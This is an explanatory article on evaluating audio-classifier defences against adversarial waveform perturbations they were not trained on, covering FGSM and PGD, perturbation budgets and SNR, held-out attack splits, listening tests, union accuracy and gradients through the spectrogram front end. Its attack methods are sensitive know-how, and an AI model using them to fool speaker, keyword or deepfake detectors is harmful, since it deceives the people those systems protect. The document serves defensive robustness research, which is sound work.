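# Testing whether audio classifier defences hold against waveform attacks they were not built for

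## Audio classifiers, waveforms and adversarial perturbations

An audio classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a recording and returns a label from a fixed list. The label might be a speaker's name, a spoken command, a kind of street noise, or whether a voice is human or synthetic. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by adding a faint signal, computed for that purpose, that listeners miss or mistake for slight hiss. Researchers have proposed many defences against such signals, but have usually tested each defence against only one or two methods of computing them. Testing a defence against other methods requires some knowledge of how a classifier processes sound and what an attacker can change.

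### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, the waveform. Each number, or sample, gives the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, a one-second clip has 16,000 samples. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a dataset of 105,829 such clips, each a single spoken word. The files store samples as 16-bit integers, and dividing by 32,768 puts them all between −1 and 1. A perturbation size such as 0.002 refers to that scale.

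Most classifiers do not work on these numbers directly. A fixed computation called the front end first turns the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which Gong, Chung and Glass presented in *AST* (2021), is a typical case. Its front end cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), one every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), and takes the Fourier transform of each:

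$$X[k,t] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\, x[n+th]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Here x[n] is the n-th sample, t counts the windows, h is the 160-sample hop, N is the window length and w[n] is a taper that fades each window at its edges. X[k,t] is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of frequency k in window t and whose angle gives its phase. This operation is the short-time Fourier transform.

The front end then squares the magnitudes, which throws the phase away, and sums them under triangular filters. The filters sit close together at low frequencies and far apart at high ones, following the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch. Last comes a logarithm. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the result, up to notation, as

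$$S[m,t] = \log\Big(\sum_k H_m[k]\,|X[k,t]|^2 + a\Big)$$

where H_m[k] is the weight of frequency k in band m, and a is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite in silence. Because a logarithm responds to ratios, a faint added signal can change a nearly silent cell of the grid a great deal while barely moving a loud one.

AST uses 128 bands, so one second of sound becomes a grid of 128 by 100 cells. Training determines everything after that point. The network cuts the grid into overlapping 16-by-16 patches (108 of them for a one-second clip) and turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. It passes the vectors through twelve transformer layers, produces one score per label and chooses the label with the highest score. Gong's team reached 98.1% accuracy on the 35 words of Speech Commands. This way of preparing the sound has changed little in a decade. *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale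 Audio Classification* (2016) used the same windows with 64 bands, and *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) still uses 128 log-mel bands at 16,000 samples a second as input to its transformer.

Some networks classify raw audio samples without a front end. In *Very Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Raw Waveforms* (2016), Dai, Dai and colleagues used first-layer filters that were 10 milliseconds long and learned during training. These became band-pass filters, each responding to its own range of frequencies, something like the first stage of a spectrogram. Their best model, with 18 layers, reached 71.7% accuracy on ten kinds of urban sound, against roughly 68% for an earlier spectrogram model, though the two groups split the data differently. Using much shorter or longer filters lowered accuracy by up to 6.6 percentage points.

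### The tasks, and why speech recognition is a different one

Speaker identification determines which of a known set of people is talking. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, often when the model was not trained on that person's voice. Keyword spotting detects a single word or short phrase, usually on a phone or smart speaker. The model must be small, and Warden points out that most of its input is silence, background noise or unrelated talk. Environmental sound classification covers sounds such as dogs, drills and car horns. Its usual benchmark, ESC-50, has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes. In music the common task is tagging, where one clip may carry several labels. Lee, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures*, applied the same raw-waveform designs to music, speech and acoustic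 scenes and matched the best results of the time in all three.

Deepfake detection has two classes, genuine and synthetic speech, and often uses raw-waveform networks. One influential line of detectors, which *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (2026) traces, fixes the input at four seconds, or 64,000 samples. The detector outputs a score, and its operator sets the threshold.

Speech recognition outputs a sequence, so it is not classification in this sense. DeepSpeech, the recogniser attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), splits a recording into 50 frames a second and gives each frame a probability for every character. A separate decoding step then searches for the text that best fits all the frames. The standard score is word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken, and it can exceed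 100%. An attack on a recogniser may have to change dozens of linked outputs, rather than the single output of a classifier. A defence can also lower the word error rate without recovering a usable sentence. Findings from speech recognition therefore only suggest what might hold for classifiers.

### What the attacker may do

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term evasion attack for modifying an input at deployment time so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. The modified input is an adversarial example, and the modification is the adversarial perturbation. If x is the original waveform and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ.

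An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "go" for a recording of "stop". With 35 words to choose from, the targeted attack is harder. Deepfake detection has two classes, so there is only one wrong label and the two attacks are the same.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each input sample. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, as white-box. In a black-box attack, they can at most submit recordings and see the output. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have the weights, but white-box tests show what the worst case looks like.

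Something has to keep the perturbation small, or the attacker could simply replace the recording. The usual device is a budget, written ε, on one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm combines the changes to all samples, so an attacker can change some samples more by changing others less. If every sample in a one-second clip at 16 kHz changes by 0.002, the L-infinity norm is 0.002 and the L2 norm is about 0.25. If instead only 160 samples (10 milliseconds) change, each by 0.02, the L2 norm is the same but the L-infinity norm is ten times larger. The first perturbation is a steady hiss and the second is a click, so there is no obvious reason to expect a defence that works against one to work against the other.

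The perturbation's loudness relative to the recording also matters, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses it in decibels. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) chose an L-infinity budget of 0.002 because it gave an SNR of about 30 dB, so the speech had about a thousand times the power of the perturbation.

### FGSM and PGD

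The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) for images:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss L, which training minimises, is high when the model with weights θ does badly at predicting the true label y of input x. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per waveform sample, and the entry is positive if raising that sample slightly would raise the loss. FGSM moves every sample by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. If the classifier uses a log-mel spectrogram, the attacker can still compute the gradient with respect to the samples, because every step of the front end is differentiable.

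Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have such large effects. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n samples and the weights have average size m. A perturbation that changes each sample by ε, with signs that all match the weights, shifts the score by εmn. With ε = 0.002 and n = 16,000, the shift is 32m, although no sample has moved by more than 0.002. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and if all weights have size m, it typically shifts the score by only about 0.25m. A classifier can therefore tolerate ordinary hiss and still fail on computed hiss that is no louder.

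Real networks bend, though, and the direction that looks worst at x may stop being the worst a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

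Here xᵗ is the waveform after t steps from a random starting point within the budget, and α is the step size. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the projection clips each sample to within ε of its original value.

PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. The speaker identifier that Jati and colleagues trained on 251 voices got 94% of clean test recordings right. FGSM with a budget of 0.002 cut its accuracy to 25%, and 100 steps of PGD at the same budget cut it to zero. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) found that deepfake detectors are also vulnerable. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording, where 0.5 is guessing.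 Six raw-waveform detectors averaged 0.75 on unaltered audio, 0.35 under FGSM and 0.09 under PGD. An AUC of 0.09 means that the fake is ranked as more genuine than the real recording in about 91% of pairs. However, the PGD budgets in this study ran up to 0.06, thirty times the budget in the speaker study.

### The 2018 speech attack and what it left open

Most of these methods come from image research. Carlini and Wagner showed that they also work on audio, using a white-box, targeted attack on the raw 16-bit samples. They took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcriptions at random for each, and made DeepSpeech output the chosen text every time. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 dB below the recording's, or about 3% of its amplitude. Generating one example took up to 5,000 gradient steps and roughly an hour on a single graphics card.

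Along the FGSM direction, the loss dropped at first and then levelled off, so a single FGSM step could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner took this as a sign that the linear explanation of adversarial examples fits audio less well than images, at least for a deep recurrent recogniser. They also found that a little random noise removed the planted text from their basic examples. Examples computed to withstand the noise kept the text but needed about 10 dB more distortion, and those that survived MP3 compression needed about 15 dB more. Anyone who proposes added noise or compression as a defence therefore has to show that it stops attacks designed to survive it.

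Their examples did not work when played through a loudspeaker, and they left open whether later ones could. They also asked whether one perturbation could fool several different models, and which defences would work on audio, since to their knowledge researchers had tried them only on images. Jati and colleagues later partly answered the question about transfer between models, for speaker identification. PGD examples computed on a large network cut a smaller network's accuracy from 98% to 8%, while examples computed on the smaller network cut the large one's accuracy from 87% to 36%.

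### Four kinds of defence and one question

Adversarial training trains the model on attacked recordings, which the trainer recomputes as the weights change. Input cleaning alters the recording before classification. Methods range from compression and smoothing to regenerating the sound with a diffusion model, as in AudioPure, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) surveys. Detection rejects inputs that show signs of an attack, such as disagreement between several models. Certified smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the recording, classifies them and takes a vote. The margin of the vote is used to calculate a radius, normally in the L2 norm, within which no perturbation should change the result. Some systems combine these defences. For example, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) couples a detector to a diffusion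 cleaner.

Each of them embodies some assumption about what the perturbation looks like. In adversarial training one can point to it in the formula. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

that is, find the weights that make the average loss small even when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in 𝒮. They restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, so that a model which withstands PGD should withstand those as well. But the argument concerns different ways of searching the same set. It promises nothing about perturbations outside 𝒮.

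An unseen attack is one whose allowed changes, or whose method of searching them, played no part in building the defence. For a model trained against PGD under an L-infinity limit, an attack with a different limit is unseen. Jati and colleagues ran the simplest test of how a defence handles such an attack. Their PGD-trained speaker identifier kept 43% accuracy against 100-step PGD and 9% against an attack that minimises the L2 norm.

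Those two numbers are not quite comparable, because PGD has to stop at 0.002, while the L2 attack has no fixed cap and looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the strength of the attacks more than their type. Work on images suggests that type matters by itself. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) took a simple two-class problem introduced by Tsipras and colleagues and proved that no classifier can beat a coin toss on it, averaged over an L-infinity attack and an attack that limits the sum of the absolute changes. They also found that training handwritten-digit models against L-infinity attacks can mask the gradients that attacks in other norms use, so the models look robust until someone attacks them without using gradients.

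## Choosing the held-out attacks, their strength and the scores

Most of what researchers know about designing such a test comes from image classification. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, put together six attacks and advised defenders not to train on them. One covers a picture with computed snowflakes, another warps it. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in a later version of the same paper, enlarged the collection to nineteen and wrote every attack in one form:

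$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here δ stands for whatever the attacker may adjust, and the fixed function A uses it to turn the recording x into a new input. For ordinary added noise, A(x, δ) is x + δ, but the form also covers other changes to the sound. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues let δ set one gain for each mel band, and A multiplies the bands by those gains. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked speech recognisers with an A that uses one network to encode the recording as features, adds δ to them, and uses a second network, called a vocoder, to turn the result into a new waveform.

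### What can be new about an attack

An attack can differ in seven ways from the one a defence's developers used. The examples below assume a classifier trained on 10-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.002.

| What is new | Example | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search method | 100 steps of PGD, or a search without gradients | Same |
| Objective | Aiming for one chosen label instead of any wrong one | Same |
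| Access | Computing the perturbation on another model and reusing it | Same |
| Budget | PGD at 0.004 | Larger |
| Norm | An L2 limit of 0.253 | Different |
| Domain | Changing spectrogram cells or a network's internal features | Different |
| Not added noise | A filter, a time warp, resynthesised speech | Different |

An attack that changes only the search method, objective or level of access is a weaker test than one that changes the set of allowed changes. Let R(S) be the share of clips for which at least one change in the allowed set S produces a wrong label. An attack limited to S can succeed on at most this share, so if training has really lowered R(S), a better optimiser cannot raise it again. An attack that uses changes outside S can exceed R(S).

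Switching to a different norm makes an attack new only if the new limit allows perturbations that the original limit excluded. An L2 ball of radius 0.002 lies inside the L-infinity limit of 0.002, because no single sample can change by more than the L2 norm of the whole perturbation.

Testers should still change the search method first, because some defences fail at that stage. Jati and colleagues trained one speaker identifier with a penalty on outputs that change quickly when the input changes. At a budget of 0.002, it got 44% of recordings right under FGSM, against 25% for the undefended model. It got 10% right under a Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, and none under 100 steps of PGD. All three attacks obey the same limit, so the model was never robust at that budget, and FGSM had missed changes to the input that fool it. By contrast, the accuracy of their PGD-trained model fell only from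 about 48% to 45% to 43% as PGD went from 10 to 20 to 100 steps.

The two kinds of test can also rank defences in opposite orders, so a tester who runs only one could pick the wrong defence. In tests on small images, *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compared adversarial training with purification, in which a generative model rebuilds the input. Adversarial training held up better when the attack changed but its budget did not, while purification did better against attacks allowed to change the input in new ways.

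The clearest example of how large the gap can get comes from detecting malicious network traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) studied four detectors that still caught familiar kinds of intrusion after an attacker altered the traffic within a budget of 0.2, but caught far fewer intrusions of a kind missing from training. The difference ranged from 23.5 percentage points for a random forest to 71.8 for a transformer. This is only an analogy, since "unseen" there means a new kind of intrusion, not a new way of computing perturbations.

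### Keeping the test attacks out of development

A developer can leak information about a test attack into a defence without training on that attack, by using results on it to choose the number of training epochs, the strength of a purifier or the threshold of a detector. Kaufmann's team therefore split their nineteen attacks, keeping eight for the final score and eleven for tuning.

Seeing the held-out results can matter a lot when deciding how long to train. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found that as image classifiers went through more epochs of adversarial training, their average score over many attacks rose while their worst score fell because of a warping attack. A developer who watched the warping results could stop early and report a better worst case than one who did not. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*,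 Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) chose the epoch by performance on the known attacks alone.

Each attack family should be used only for training, only for tuning or only for the final test. If a developer tunes a purifier on one L2 attack, a second L2 attack with a different optimiser is no longer unseen. For an audio classifier, a reasonable division would use L-infinity PGD for training, a spectrogram attack for tuning, and L2 perturbations, filters and resynthesised speech for the final test. MultiRobustBench distinguishes between full, partial and no knowledge of the test attacks, and a report on a defence should state which of the three applies.

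These restrictions apply only to the defender. Kaufmann's team gave their attackers full access to each model and required defenders to let the attackers compute gradients. An attacker may also tune step sizes and iteration counts against the finished defence, preferably on clips outside the test set.

Attack suites can overfit as well. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It reports results separately for training models and held-out models, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Separating the models and varying the number of queries are both worth copying, because a suite chosen for breaking one architecture may do poorly on another that has no defence, and a suite that stops too soon makes every model look more robust than it is.

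### Matching the strength of added noise

Suppose a defence keeps 70% accuracy against one attack and 30% against another. The second attack may be of a kind the defence cannot handle, or it may just be stronger. To tell which, a tester has to measure the strength of both attacks on the same scale.

Take a one-second clip with 16,000 samples and a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.05, where RMS is the square root of the average squared sample. An attacker moves every sample up or down by the full L-infinity budget of 0.002. The perturbation's RMS is then also 0.002, so

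$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.002} \approx 28\ \mathrm{dB}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = 0.002\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.253$$

Many other perturbations have the same L2 norm and therefore the same SNR on this clip. The table compares three of them, assuming the recording is equally loud throughout.

| Perturbation | Largest change | L2 norm | SNR, whole clip | SNR, worst 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
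| All 16,000 samples by 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.253 | 28 dB | 28 dB |
| 160 neighbouring samples by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.253 | 28 dB | 8 dB |
| One sample by 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 28 dB | 8 dB |

An L2 limit of 0.253 allows all three. It defines the smallest L2 ball that contains every perturbation allowed by the L-infinity limit of 0.002. Switching to it keeps the maximum energy the same but adds new perturbations, including spikes of up to about 126 times ε. If accuracy falls after the switch, and both searches worked properly, the new perturbations are the cause.

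Matching the attacks' energy does not make them sound alike, though. The spike is five times the RMS level of the recording, yet SNR over the whole clip is the same for the spike as for the steady hiss in the first row. SNR in the worst short window distinguishes the spike from the hiss, but it still scores the burst and the spike alike and ignores how well the recording masks either one.

Level and length matter too. On a quiet clip with an RMS of 0.005, the same ε of 0.002 gives an SNR of only 8 dB. If a tester keeps an L2 limit of 0.253 but moves to four-second clips, the available RMS halves and the SNR rises to 34 dB. It is safer to fix the SNR and compute the limit for each clip:

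$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

For a minimum-norm attack, the tester can instead measure the SNR of the perturbations it finds. Jati's team did this for the L2 attack that left their PGD-trained model with 9% accuracy. Its perturbations averaged about 75 dB, against roughly 30 dB for PGD at 0.002. The L2 attack was much fainter, so its success is hard to explain by greater strength. However, a minimum-norm search makes larger perturbations when a model is harder to fool, so the ones that broke the PGD-trained model may have been louder than the average.

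A perturbation 75 dB below a recording with an RMS of 0.05 has an RMS of about 0.000009, less than a third of one step of 16-bit audio. Rounding could erase some of it. Anyone testing such an attack should save each clip as a file and reload it before scoring.

A minimum-norm attack is convenient because a single run gives results for every strength. To get the accuracy at 30 dB, the tester counts a clip as misclassified if the attack succeeded on it at an SNR of 30 dB or higher. The tester can then plot accuracy against SNR and compare the attack with PGD runs at several budgets on the same axis.

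### Filters, resynthesised speech and listeners

SNR treats every difference from the original as noise, so it is a poor measure of audible change when an attack does more than add noise. Raising the volume of a clip by 10%, or 0.8 dB, is barely noticeable. But the difference from the original is a copy of the recording at a tenth of its amplitude, so the SNR is 20 dB, which is lower than the SNR for the hiss in the example above. Reversing the sign of every sample normally makes no audible difference but gives an SNR of −6 dB. A vocoder may reproduce a voice well without reproducing its phase. If its output has the same power as the original and is uncorrelated with it, the SNR is −3 dB.

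The budgets of such attacks can't be meaningfully compared with waveform budgets either. In the attack by Dettmer and colleagues, ε limits each band's gain to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so at ε = 1 the attacker may silence a band completely. A waveform budget has different units, so a filter budget of 0.1 is not meaningfully fifty times a waveform budget of 0.002. Dettmer's team suggest limiting later versions of the attack by SNR and running a study with listeners. The volume example is a reason to prefer the listening study.

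Liao and colleagues considered exact norm matching "not meaningful" across such different attacks, and instead discarded settings that fell below a minimum score on three automatic predictors of speech quality. This excludes bad-sounding attacks, but those that pass may still differ considerably in how noticeable they are.

Some automatic predictors, such as the telephone-industry standard PESQ, compare the altered speech with the original. PESQ scores range from −0.5 to 4.5, and Jati's team found scores above 4.0 for their L-infinity attacks at a budget of 0.0005, which was already enough to make the classifier fail. Other predictors, such as DNSMOS, rate a clip without an original. They can assess resynthesised speech whose samples no longer line up with the source, but they could also give a high score to fluent speech that has the wrong word or the wrong voice. Neither kind was built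 for non-speech sounds such as dog barks or drills. The newer predictors are neural networks, so an attacker who includes one in the objective may fool it along with the classifier.

Listening tests avoid most of this. The best model for one is a study of images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people an original picture and an attacked version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three sizes each and collected about 14,000 answers. Some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of those different, which is the false-alarm rate. They then set a small, a medium and a large budget for each kind of attack, so that at each level people noticed the different kinds about equally often.

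The same procedure would work for sound. A tester would play pairs at several budgets, plot the share of pairs that listeners call different, and pick for each attack the budget at which that share reaches, say, 20%. The hiss, the filter and the resynthesised voice would then be matched on how noticeable they are, which norms cannot capture. Laidlaw's team also found a way to estimate noticeability without human judges. The distance between two pictures in the internal activations of an image network correlated at 0.94 with how noticeable the attacks were, while L-infinity and L2 distances varied widely between kinds of attack. They suggested extending the approach to audio, where an equivalent distance would need its own check against listeners.

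The questions to ask listeners depend on the threat. Liao's team asked ten volunteers whether an attacked clip differed from its original, whether it sounded distorted when played alone, and what words it contained. Volunteers could not tell the clips apart in 86% of pairs, and found no significant distortion in 92% of clips played alone. Their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%. For a deepfake detector, the relevant question is whether a clip sounds distorted when played alone, since a victim of voice fraud has no original to compare it with. For a speaker identifier, listeners must also judge whether the voice still sounds like the same person.

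### Using trained models as the yardstick

Image researchers have another way to equalise attacks, which needs no listeners. An attack counts as strong if even a model trained specifically against it does badly. Kang and colleagues trained models on each attack at a series of budgets, doubling each time, and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each test budget. They called this the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. A defence M then gets a score for attack A over six budgets:

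$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

A score of 100 means the defence does as well as training on the attack itself. At the weakest budget they considered, specially trained models did almost as well as on clean pictures. At the strongest, those models fell below 25% accuracy or the attack confused people. From that range, they picked the six budgets whose ATA values were closest to those of the L-infinity attack, so that every attack would be about equally hard.

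Testing an attack at several sizes guards against reporting that a defence carries over when it only resists small perturbations. Kang's team ran the warping attack on a model trained on L2 perturbations. The model seemed to resist small warps well but had no resistance to large ones.

The scores also showed a trade-off that the usual test misses. As Kang's team raised the L-infinity training budget from 4 to 16 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training on L2 perturbations gave a higher average, up to 50.7. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

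For audio, the main obstacle is training time. Dettmer's team found that adversarial training took up to ten times as long as ordinary training on their larger datasets, and this method needs several adversarially trained models for every attack. If that training goes badly, the ATA will be too low and every other defence will look better than it should. Two attacks that are equally hard to train against may also differ greatly in how they sound, so this method and a listening test measure different things.

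### Accuracy under each attack and under the worst one

The basic result is a table of accuracies, with one row for each attack and budget. Averaging the rows is common but can hide a complete failure. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a large image network that had no adversarial training, and it averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight held-out attacks, nearly double the 10.0% of a smaller network trained on L-infinity perturbations. But the large network got nothing right under one of the eight, an attack on the image's compressed JPEG form, and an attacker who knew this would always use that attack.

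A stricter score gives the attacker a free choice for each clip. A clip counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, and the share of such clips is the union accuracy. It cannot be computed from the separate accuracies. Suppose two attacks each leave 60 of 100 clips correct. If both break the same 40 clips, the union accuracy is 60%. If they break 40 different clips each, it is 20%. With aᵢ as the accuracy under attack i, the general limits are

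$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - a_i)\Big) \;\le\; a_{\mathrm{union}} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

Union accuracy can fall near either end of its possible range. The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues includes an image classifier with 62.2% accuracy against an L2 attack and 61.5% against a spatial one. Its union accuracy was 55.0%, out of a possible range of 23.7% to 61.5%, so the two attacks mostly broke the same pictures. Its developers had trained it on both attacks. Union accuracy is usually much worse against unseen attacks. Another model from the study, trained only on L2 perturbations, averaged 44% accuracy over twelve attacks but had a union accuracy of 0.1%. To calculate union accuracy for an audio classifier, a tester needs to store the outcome for every clip under every attack.

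Laidlaw's team found a similar collapse and a partial remedy. Their L-infinity-trained classifier kept 55.7% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, but only 0.5% against the union of five kinds of attack. A model they trained on perturbations limited by the network-based distance reached 32.5% on the same union, although it had trained on none of the five. When they attacked this model with a search under that distance, its accuracy fell to 2.4%. Union accuracy therefore depends on which attacks are included, and adding one cannot raise it, so union scores from papers with different lists of attacks are not comparable.

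MultiRobustBench uses a slightly different worst case, the lowest score on any single attack over the whole test set. It covers nine kinds of attack at twenty strengths, and divides a defence's accuracy on each attack by the accuracy of a model trained directly on that attack. Among the sixteen image defences Dai and colleagues tested, the highest average score was 67.8 out of 100. A different defence had the highest worst-case score, 3.3. Adding a million synthetic training images to one method raised its average score but barely changed its worst-case score.

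Defences that use random numbers need a control without attacks. Suppose a purifier spoils a random 5% of clips on each run, even when there is no attack. Over twelve runs, only 54% of clips would come through every time. A tester who takes the worst of twelve attacks on such a defence should also take the worst of twelve clean runs. Otherwise, errors caused by the defence's randomness will be counted as vulnerability to attack.

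### Damage removed

Attacks differ in how much harm they do to an undefended model, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. One correction is to ask what share of the added errors the defence takes away:

$$\text{damage removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{defended attacked error} - \text{defended clean error}}{\text{undefended attacked error} - \text{undefended clean error}}$$

A value of 1 means the attack no longer adds any errors, and 0 means it adds as many as before. The tester has to recompute the attack on the defended system, since perturbations computed on the undefended model would make almost any defence look effective.

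The speaker identifiers of Jati's team, with accuracies averaged over ten runs, show what this score does well and where it misleads.

| Attack | Undefended accuracy | PGD-trained accuracy | Damage removed | FGSM-trained accuracy | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | – | 82% | – |
| FGSM | 25% | 73% | 72% | 20% | 10% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 2% | 58% | 63% | 9% | 21% |
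| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 43% | 48% | 0% | 13% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 13% |

The PGD-trained model scores between 48% and 72% on L-infinity attacks but 12% on the L2 attack, so most of the benefit did not carry over to the other norm.

The FGSM-trained model shows that damage removed can be a misleading score. Under the L2 attack, the model gets every recording wrong, yet its damage removed is 13%, slightly above that of the PGD-trained model, which gets 9% right. This happens because the FGSM-trained model makes more mistakes on clean recordings, so the attack has fewer correct answers to change. Under FGSM, it does worse than the undefended model, but its damage removed is still 10%.

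A second ratio fixes this by accounting for the clean accuracy that the defence loses. It divides the defence's gain in accuracy under attack by the accuracy that the undefended model lost to the attack. For the L2 attack, the PGD-trained model gets 9/94, or about 10%, and the FGSM-trained model gets zero. Damage removed is still useful for comparing one defence across several attacks, because the defence's clean error is the same for every attack. It should not be used to rank defences whose clean accuracies differ, and it should always be reported with the accuracies used to calculate it.

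### Clean accuracy, repeated runs and intervals

Every results table should include clean accuracy because a defence can gain robustness by sacrificing it. In MultiRobustBench, the three defences with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracy of the sixteen. Papers also measure robustness differently. Some report the share of all clips that the model classifies correctly under attack, while others report the share of initially correct clips that the attack causes it to misclassify. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and an attack makes it misclassify a quarter of the clips it got right, its accuracy under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%. Either measure is fine as long as the paper states which one it uses.

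A score then needs an interval for two separate reasons. The test set is a sample, and training is partly random.

The first source of error is easy to calculate. If a classifier gets 60% of 100 clips right, the 95% interval is about ±10 points. With 400 clips, the size of the usual test portion of ESC-50, it is about ±5, and with 10,000 it is about ±1. Ratios are less certain. If an attack adds 16 errors to the undefended model and 8 to the defended one, damage removed is 50%, but that figure depends on a difference of only eight clips. Weak attacks often produce such ratios, so it makes sense to set a minimum for the added error in advance and report no ratio below it. For ratios above the minimum, a tester can resample the clips many times with replacement, recompute the ratio each time and report the range of the middle 95% of values.

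Measuring the second source of variation requires retraining the model from a different random start, however many clips are tested. Dettmer's team trained five undefended copies of each classifier and plotted 95% intervals, which were widest on ESC-50, the smallest of their three datasets. But they adversarially trained only one model for each budget, so small differences between those models could be due to chance.

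Five runs can be enough when the effect is large and the comparison is paired. The study of network intrusions is a good example. For each of its five seeds, it subtracted detection of unseen intrusions from detection of perturbed ones. It then tested whether the five differences averaged zero, and corrected for repeating the test on four models. All twenty differences were positive, and the smallest average gap, 23.5 points, had an interval of ±7.5. The result was convincing because the differences were large relative to their spread. Five differences in the same direction are weak evidence by themselves, since five fair coins all land the same way up once in sixteen throws. An audio defence that gains three points on an unseen attack would need far more runs, or runs that vary much less.

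## Computing attacks on the raw waveform

All these scores are valid only if the attacker has found something close to the worst perturbation the budget allows. When the classifier reads a spectrogram, the search for that perturbation has to include the front end that computes the spectrogram, because an attacker who supplies a recording controls only its samples.

### From the loss back to the samples

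PGD needs to know how the loss changes when one sample changes. The chain rule gives the answer by multiplying the derivatives of the stages in between. Let E[m,t] be the energy in mel band m of window t, so that the log-mel cell is S[m,t] = log(E[m,t] + a). Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x[n]} = \sum_{t,m} \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial S[m,t]}}_{\text{classifier}}\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{E[m,t]+a}}_{\text{logarithm}}\;\sum_k \underbrace{H_m[k]}_{\text{mel bands}}\;\underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Re}\Big(\overline{X[k,t]}\;w[j]\,e^{-2\pi i k j/N}\Big)}_{\text{Fourier transform}}$$

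where j = n − th is the sample's position within window t, and the bar marks the complex conjugate. The sum covers only the windows that contain the sample. With windows of 400 samples and a hop of 160, that is two or three.

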